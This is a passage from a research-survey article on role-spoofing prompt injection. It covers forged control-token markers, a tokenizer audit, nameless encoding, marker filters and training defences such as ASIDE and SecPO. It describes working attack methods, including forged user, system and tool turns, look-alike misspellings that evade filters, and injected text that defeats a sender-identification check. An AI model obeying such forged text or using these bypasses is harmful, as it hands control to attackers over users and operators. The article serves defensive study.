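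This is consistent with the identity gap. Zhan and colleagues used the same wording in Matched and Split, so their comparison could not measure the effect of style. Ye and colleagues could not measure what a model's own control tokens add, because their fake headers imitated other models' templates.

Even on recent commercial models, style and spelling can be enough to give forged text a user's authority. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) combined text that sounded like a user's request with forged markers, which reached the models as ordinary text. To separate impersonation from willingness to do harm, the researchers also had the user make the same requests directly. On AgentDojo's office tasks, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 complied with injected requests about as often as with the user's. Claude Opus 5 complied with 29.7% of the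 injected requests and 28.6% of the user's, and GPT-5.4 with 47.8% and 49.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 showed a larger difference, complying with 22.0% of the injected requests and 34.8% of the user's.

The test favored the attacker, who could insert any text into a tool result without the software altering it. It also had no condition with real control tokens, so it doesn't show how much they would have helped the attacker. They would probably have helped very little against GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, since the injected requests already worked about as well as genuine ones.

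Models also differ in what misleads them. When Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a passage came from a tool, misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but false markers did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. Training against one kind of deception did little to prevent the other. Training Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content raised its accuracy against false markers to at most 36.2%, and training it on false markers gave no protection against misleading content.

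They had more success with a probe that estimates whether each token comes from a tool. The server records the true source of every message, so it can raise an alarm when the probe indicates the model has mistaken part of a tool result for the user's words. The probe separated clean conversations from successful impersonations almost perfectly, although the researchers had trained it on conversations made of random tokens. It can't detect an injection that persuades a model without impersonating anyone.

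## An audit of 256 tokenizers and a way to make control tokens unforgeable

If forged text gets much of its authority from control tokens, a tokenizer that never produces them from an outsider's text should weaken the attack. In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, Willison (2024) relayed AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's warning that the usual handling of typed markers resembles SQL injection. Willison pointed to `split_special_tokens`, a setting in Hugging Face's Transformers library that encodes such markers as ordinary text. He expected the library's function for filling in chat templates to be a better option but wanted confirmation.

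Two years later, in *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang and colleagues tested both. Neither is reliable.

### What the audit found

The researchers started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. They dropped 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers could not be loaded without running the publisher's code, which left 256. They filled in each model's template with sample conversations to find its control tokens, then typed the corresponding markers into a user's message and checked which identifiers the tokenizer produced.

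By default, all 256 tokenizers turned typed markers into control tokens. The template function gave the same result for 99.6% of them, or all but one. With the protective setting on, 56.6% still failed:

| Developer | Tokenizers | Still forgeable with the setting on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
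| Meta, Google and OpenAI | 16 | 0.0% |
| Others | 132 | 50.8% |

The setting covers only tokens that the tokenizer's configuration labels "special", and 56.2% of the tokenizers had at least one control token without that label. These were most often the markers around tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning. Hugging Face's documentation suggests that developers may leave the label off because software can skip special tokens when it converts a model's output back to text, and applications need the markers to find tool calls. The documentation also shows that the setting is off by default.

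Zhan and colleagues made a similar count, but continued down the download list until they had 400 usable chat models. They grouped tokenizers that behave identically into 67 configurations. In 33 of these, the setting missed at least one tool or reasoning marker that an attacker could forge. Those 33 cover 255 of the 400 models, or 64%, which is about as close to 57% as one could expect given the slightly different samples and definitions.

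Only four of the 400 models had a system or user marker that the setting missed. Turning it on therefore keeps control tokens out of nearly all forged system and user turns, but many forged tool results can still contain them. When Zhan and colleagues built forged text from tool markers alone, control tokens raised its success rate by 9.4 to 19.9 percentage points on the four models they tested. On every model, this attack's success rate was 18 to 51 points lower than that of a forged system turn.

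Both audits examined tokenizers as published, but a company that runs one of these models can add its own protection. Neither audit covers commercial services that accept only text and encode it on their own servers.

### Control tokens without names

An ordinary tokenizer uses the same function for the template, which has to produce control tokens, and for messages, which never should. Yang and colleagues separate the two jobs by making a copy of the tokenizer for messages. In the copy, they empty the table that links each marker's spelling to its reserved identifier and remove the step that adds markers to the start or end of a text. The copy has the same vocabulary and splits words the same way, but it no longer recognises the spellings of control tokens.

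The software then encodes each conversation in four steps:

1. Fill in the chat template with a placeholder for each message.
2. Find the markers in the result, all of which must come from the template because it contains no messages yet.
3. Write the reserved identifiers for those markers directly.
4. Put the messages back and encode everything between the markers with the nameless copy.

Suppose a customer of the translation service types "Good morning" followed by Qwen3's marker for opening a turn:

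| Part of the prompt | Written by | Usual encoding | Nameless encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the user's turn | Template | One control token | One control token |
| "Good morning" | Customer | Ordinary tokens | The same ordinary tokens |
| Another copy of that marker | Customer | One control token | Six ordinary tokens |
| Marker that closes the turn | Template | One control token | One control token |

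The guarantee is

E_c(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t

Here t is any text an attacker might write, E_c is the nameless copy, and E_c(t) is the set of identifiers it produces from t. C is the set of reserved identifiers that the template uses. The symbol ∩ means the overlap between two sets, and ∅ is the empty set. The formula means that no typed text can become a control token.

No attack tests are needed to establish this, because the emptied table was the only way for text to produce those identifiers. Yang and colleagues still tested 16,415 altered markers to check their program. The usual encoding turned 27.3% of them into control tokens, the protective setting 5.1%, and the copy with the names removed none.

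The argument depends on the control tokens being separate from the ordinary vocabulary. Zhan and colleagues, who built a similar encoder, found an exception in Kimi-K2, where five tool markers have identifiers within the ordinary vocabulary. For this model, their encoder splits the text into the shortest sequence of tokens that includes no reserved identifier. Such a sequence always exists because the vocabulary includes every individual byte as a token.

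Small changes to the software can undo the protection or damage the text. If a later program converts the tokens back to text and encodes the whole prompt again, the typed markers become control tokens. Zhan and colleagues also warn against calling the tokenizer's splitting step directly. Calling it directly avoids control tokens, but it loses leading spaces and some accents and returns nothing for emoji. A developer who tested it only on markers, which are plain ASCII, would not notice these losses.

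The French AI company Mistral was already using this principle. On its documentation page *Control Tokens*, the company tells developers to write these identifiers directly and encode messages separately, because control tokens "do not exist in the string spectrum". But one of its models, Ministral-3-8B, accepted forged markers when Yang and colleagues used the usual encoding. The protection evidently depends on the software that prepares the prompt, so running the same model with a different program can remove it.

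### Filtering out the markers instead

A simpler defence is to search each message for the model's markers and delete them, replace them with a placeholder, or rewrite them in look-alike characters. All three filters blocked all 16,415 altered markers in the test. But they also change the message, which matters if a user asks about a chat template or wants help with a log file that contains markers.

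Yang and colleagues measured this cost with 200 questions about short transcripts. The model had to copy the transcript, name its first marker, count the markers, or replace each one with the word "REDACTED". These are the average scores for five models:

| Handling of typed markers | Copying | Redacting | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual encoding | 6.8% | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Delete | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
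| Replace with a placeholder | 0.0% | 50.0% | 23.0% |
| Rewrite in look-alike characters | 0.0% | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| Nameless encoding | 74.0% | 41.6% | 59.9% |

The usual encoding scores badly partly because a model that copies an end-of-turn marker ends its own reply. The filters make exact copying impossible. Two filters did slightly better than nameless encoding at redaction, but redaction is the only task where losing the markers hardly matters.

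Nameless encoding has almost no effect on how models handle text without markers. It produced the same tokens as the usual encoding for every attack-free prompt. Average accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 89.1% for the usual encoding, a difference due to random variation in one model. Zhan and colleagues' encoder also changed no tokens in 562 harmless tool outputs.

### Which attacks it stopped

Yang and colleagues then used these defences against the fixed-string injections described in the previous section. The injected instruction stayed the same, and only the markers around it varied. The system message described the task but didn't warn about injections.

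| Markers around the instruction | Usual encoding | Markers deleted | Nameless encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled look-alikes | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 74.6% | 92.8% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 34.0% | 7.4% |

Nameless encoding did best against forged tool results, but that average covers only the two models whose templates have a tool role. On Qwen3.8-27B, the attack's success rate fell from 66.2% to 14.5%. On Ministral, the attack hardly ever worked with either encoding. The Qwen result is still useful because the usual protective setting would miss six of that model's eight control tokens, which lack the "special" label.

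Forged user turns succeeded almost as often as before. Deleting the markers worked better against them, because it removed the markers' text as well as their token IDs. But an attacker can get around both defences by misspelling the markers. The misspelled versions never become control tokens and don't match the filter's list, so attacks using them succeeded 93.0% of the time under every defence.

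The forged system turn's success rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.8% to 51.7% on Gemma-4-31B. Yang and colleagues note that without control tokens, the forged text stays inside the user's current message. With control tokens, the forged system turn closes and a new, empty user turn begins, so the model may have treated the instruction as background instead of as the request to answer. This also explains why the new rate of 68.0% is close to the 62.4% for an instruction without markers.

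The increase is less alarming than it looks, since an attacker who knew the usual encoding was in place would have chosen a forged user turn, which worked 99.9% of the time. A fairer measure of a defence is how well the best remaining attack does. Taking the most successful of the tested attacks on each model and averaging over the five models gives:

| System message | Usual encoding | Markers deleted | Nameless encoding |
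|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 99.9% | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| Task and a warning to treat the user's message as data | 74.1% | 49.1% | 49.0% |

The tests with the warning did not include forged system turns. By this measure, neither defence has much effect on its own, and deleting the markers is as effective as nameless encoding. The main reason to prefer nameless encoding is that it leaves the user's text intact.

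Zhan and colleagues found the same weakness when the attacker could try more spellings. On four models, their encoder lowered the attacker's best success rate for harmful tool calls by 10.8 to 51.8 points when the attacker could choose among six alternative spellings fixed in advance, but by only 1.6 to 12.2 points when the attacker could test more than a hundred per model. An attacker can test spellings privately on an open-weight model, so the smaller figures better reflect how much the encoder would help against a serious attack.

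### Appearance and identifier

Without the warning, the markers' appearance raised a forged user turn's success rate by 30.4 percentage points, and the identifier added another 7.1. Nearly all of those 7.1 points came from Ministral, where control tokens raised the success rate from 67.2% to 100%. On the other four models, the markers' appearance alone already gave a success rate of at least 98%, so the identifier could add at most 2 points.

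With the warning, the average success rates are 33.7% with no markers, 43.4% with markers as ordinary tokens and 69.9% with control tokens. The split reverses:

appearance: 43.4 − 33.7 = 9.7 points

identifier: 69.9 − 43.4 = 26.5 points

Nearly all of the 26.5 points come from Ministral and Llama. On Qwen3.8-27B, the identifier mattered little for forged user turns but a lot for forged tool results. With the warning in place, nameless encoding cut the success rate of forged tool results from 53.4% to 0.7%.

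### Why the two studies disagree

Zhan and colleagues reported identity gaps of 39 to 66 points on three of their four model families, far more than the 7.1 points above. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation:

| Test on Llama-3.1-8B | No markers | Markers as ordinary tokens | Control tokens | Gain from control tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, no warning | 63.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.3 points |
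| Yang and colleagues, with warning | 4.1% | 50.0% | 98.3% | 48.3 points |
| Zhan and colleagues, harmful action | 51.6% | 39.7% | 98.2% | 58.5 points |
| Zhan and colleagues, data theft | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.5% | 50.4 points |

(The last two rows use the Reserved condition, without the control for extra tokens, because Yang and colleagues had no such control.)

The baseline explains most of the difference. In the first row, the attack already succeeded 99.7% of the time with ordinary tokens, so control tokens could add almost nothing. When the warning lowered that baseline, control tokens raised the success rate by about as much as Zhan and colleagues found.

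The forged role explains little on Llama. Zhan and colleagues mostly forged system turns, but forging a user turn instead gave a gap of 55.2 points, compared with 57.7 for a system turn measured alongside it. They also tried two alternative forged conversations. One of these, a short assistant reply followed by a user turn, was much like the one Yang and colleagues used, and it also gave a gap of about 55 points. The role matters more on GLM-4.5, where forging a user turn instead of a system turn reduced the gap from 59.0 to 34.1 points.

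The remaining differences are the task and where the text appeared. Yang and colleagues put the injection in the user's message and asked for a harmless string, while Zhan and colleagues put it in a tool result and asked for a harmful action or private data. A model has good reason to follow instructions in a user's message but little reason to follow those in a tool result, so it is probably more likely to obey forged text in a user's message. Neither study tested this explanation by changing the place while keeping the task the same.

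For an agent that reads mail from strangers, the figures for tool results and the figures with a warning are more relevant than the 7.1-point average.

### Training models to separate instructions from data

Look-alike markers still work after the tokenizer is fixed, so a developer also has to change how the model responds to untrusted text. One approach is to mark every token of that text in a way an outsider can't imitate. The application labels each part of the input as instructions or data, and the model represents the same word differently depending on the label.

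*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) does this by rotating the vector of every data token by 90 degrees. It divides the vector's numbers into pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotation preserves the distances between data tokens, so what the model has learned about words largely carries over, but the model still needs further training to use the new vectors. An earlier method, ISE, adds a learned vector to each token according to its role.

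Across six models, ASIDE lowered the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect text injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another, even though the training included no attacks. To check that the rotation was responsible, Zverev and colleagues removed it from only the injected words, and the model then followed the injected instruction almost twice as often.

Yang and colleagues tested three released versions of one model. The versions differ only in how they separate instructions from data. In the three rows with two figures, the first figure is for the usual encoding and the second is for nameless encoding.

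| | No separation | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack, usual encoding | 86.1% | 85.1% | 74.7% |
| Success of look-alike markers | 74.0% / 74.0% | 5.4% / 5.4% | 0.3% / 0.3% |
| Success of a forged user turn | 61.1% / 60.8% | 26.0% / 2.0% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| Success of a forged system turn | 98.0% / 66.6% | 20.6% / 63.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

They conclude that such training lowers accuracy by 11.4 points and that nameless encoding then adds no further benefit. This is true of ASIDE but not of ISE, which lost only one point of accuracy. Adding nameless encoding to ISE nearly eliminated successful forgeries of user turns but tripled the success of forged system turns.

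The 11.4-point loss conflicts with Zverev and colleagues' claim that ASIDE causes no loss of performance. They measured how often the model carried out instructions and how its answers compared with those of an older model. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on three tasks with short correct answers, such as judging whether a review was positive. A model could do well on Zverev and colleagues' tests and still misread rotated text more often. The loss comes from a single released model, so it may not be typical of the method.

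Another option is to train the model on examples of forgery, but the examples have to match the kind of attack. The Qwen model that Edelman and colleagues trained against misleading content was still easy to fool with false markers. When they trained it on false markers instead, it identified the sender correctly every time, even with marker formats it had not seen in training, including Qwen's own.

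An experiment with a small model trained from scratch suggests why training against misleading content is not enough. In ordinary conversations, a model gives the same answers whether it relies only on genuine control tokens or on anything resembling them, so the training data don't favour the safer behaviour. Training against misleading content made the small model rely more on markers, whether genuine or false, and it began to treat false markers as genuine.

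Edelman and colleagues also tried asking a model who sent each passage and comparing its answer with the server's records. This caught every injection until they added a sentence to the injected text telling the model how to answer. Detection then fell to 0% on Gemma 4 31B and 25% on Qwen3.5-27B. Their probe of the model's internal values still caught every injection on both models.

The strongest recent results come from training against an automated attacker. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, show a model pairs of responses to text that contains an injection, a good one that ignores the injection and a bad one that follows it. Training increases this margin:

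margin = β log [new(good) ÷ ref(good)] − β log [new(bad) ÷ ref(bad)]

Here new(good) and new(bad) are the probabilities the model in training gives the two responses, ref(good) and ref(bad) are the original model's probabilities, and β sets the strength of the comparison. The model in training reads the injected text. In SecPO, the original model reads the same text without the injection, whereas in an earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, it reads the injected text too.

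Suppose the original model's odds are 9 to 1 for the bad response when the injection is present and 9 to 1 for the good response when it is absent. If training brings the new model to even odds with the injection present, Meta-SecAlign scores this as a ninefold improvement and weakens the training signal from then on, whereas SecPO scores it as nine times worse than the target and keeps training the model toward the good response.

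Chen and colleagues also had another language model make up to 240 attempts to improve each injection in the training data. They reused these injections to train Qwen3.6-27B, then tested it on 80 AgentDojo cases against an attacker who could make 800 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded in 8.8% of cases against the trained model, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 81.3% against the original model. The average score on six tests of ordinary ability barely changed, from 88.9% to 89.1%.

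SecPO puts untrusted text in its own message role and relies on the software to keep it there. Chen and colleagues reasonably expect this of a well-written library, but none of the 256 tokenizers in the audit did it by default. A developer who trains a model with SecPO still needs nameless encoding, or something equivalent, to keep untrusted text in its role.
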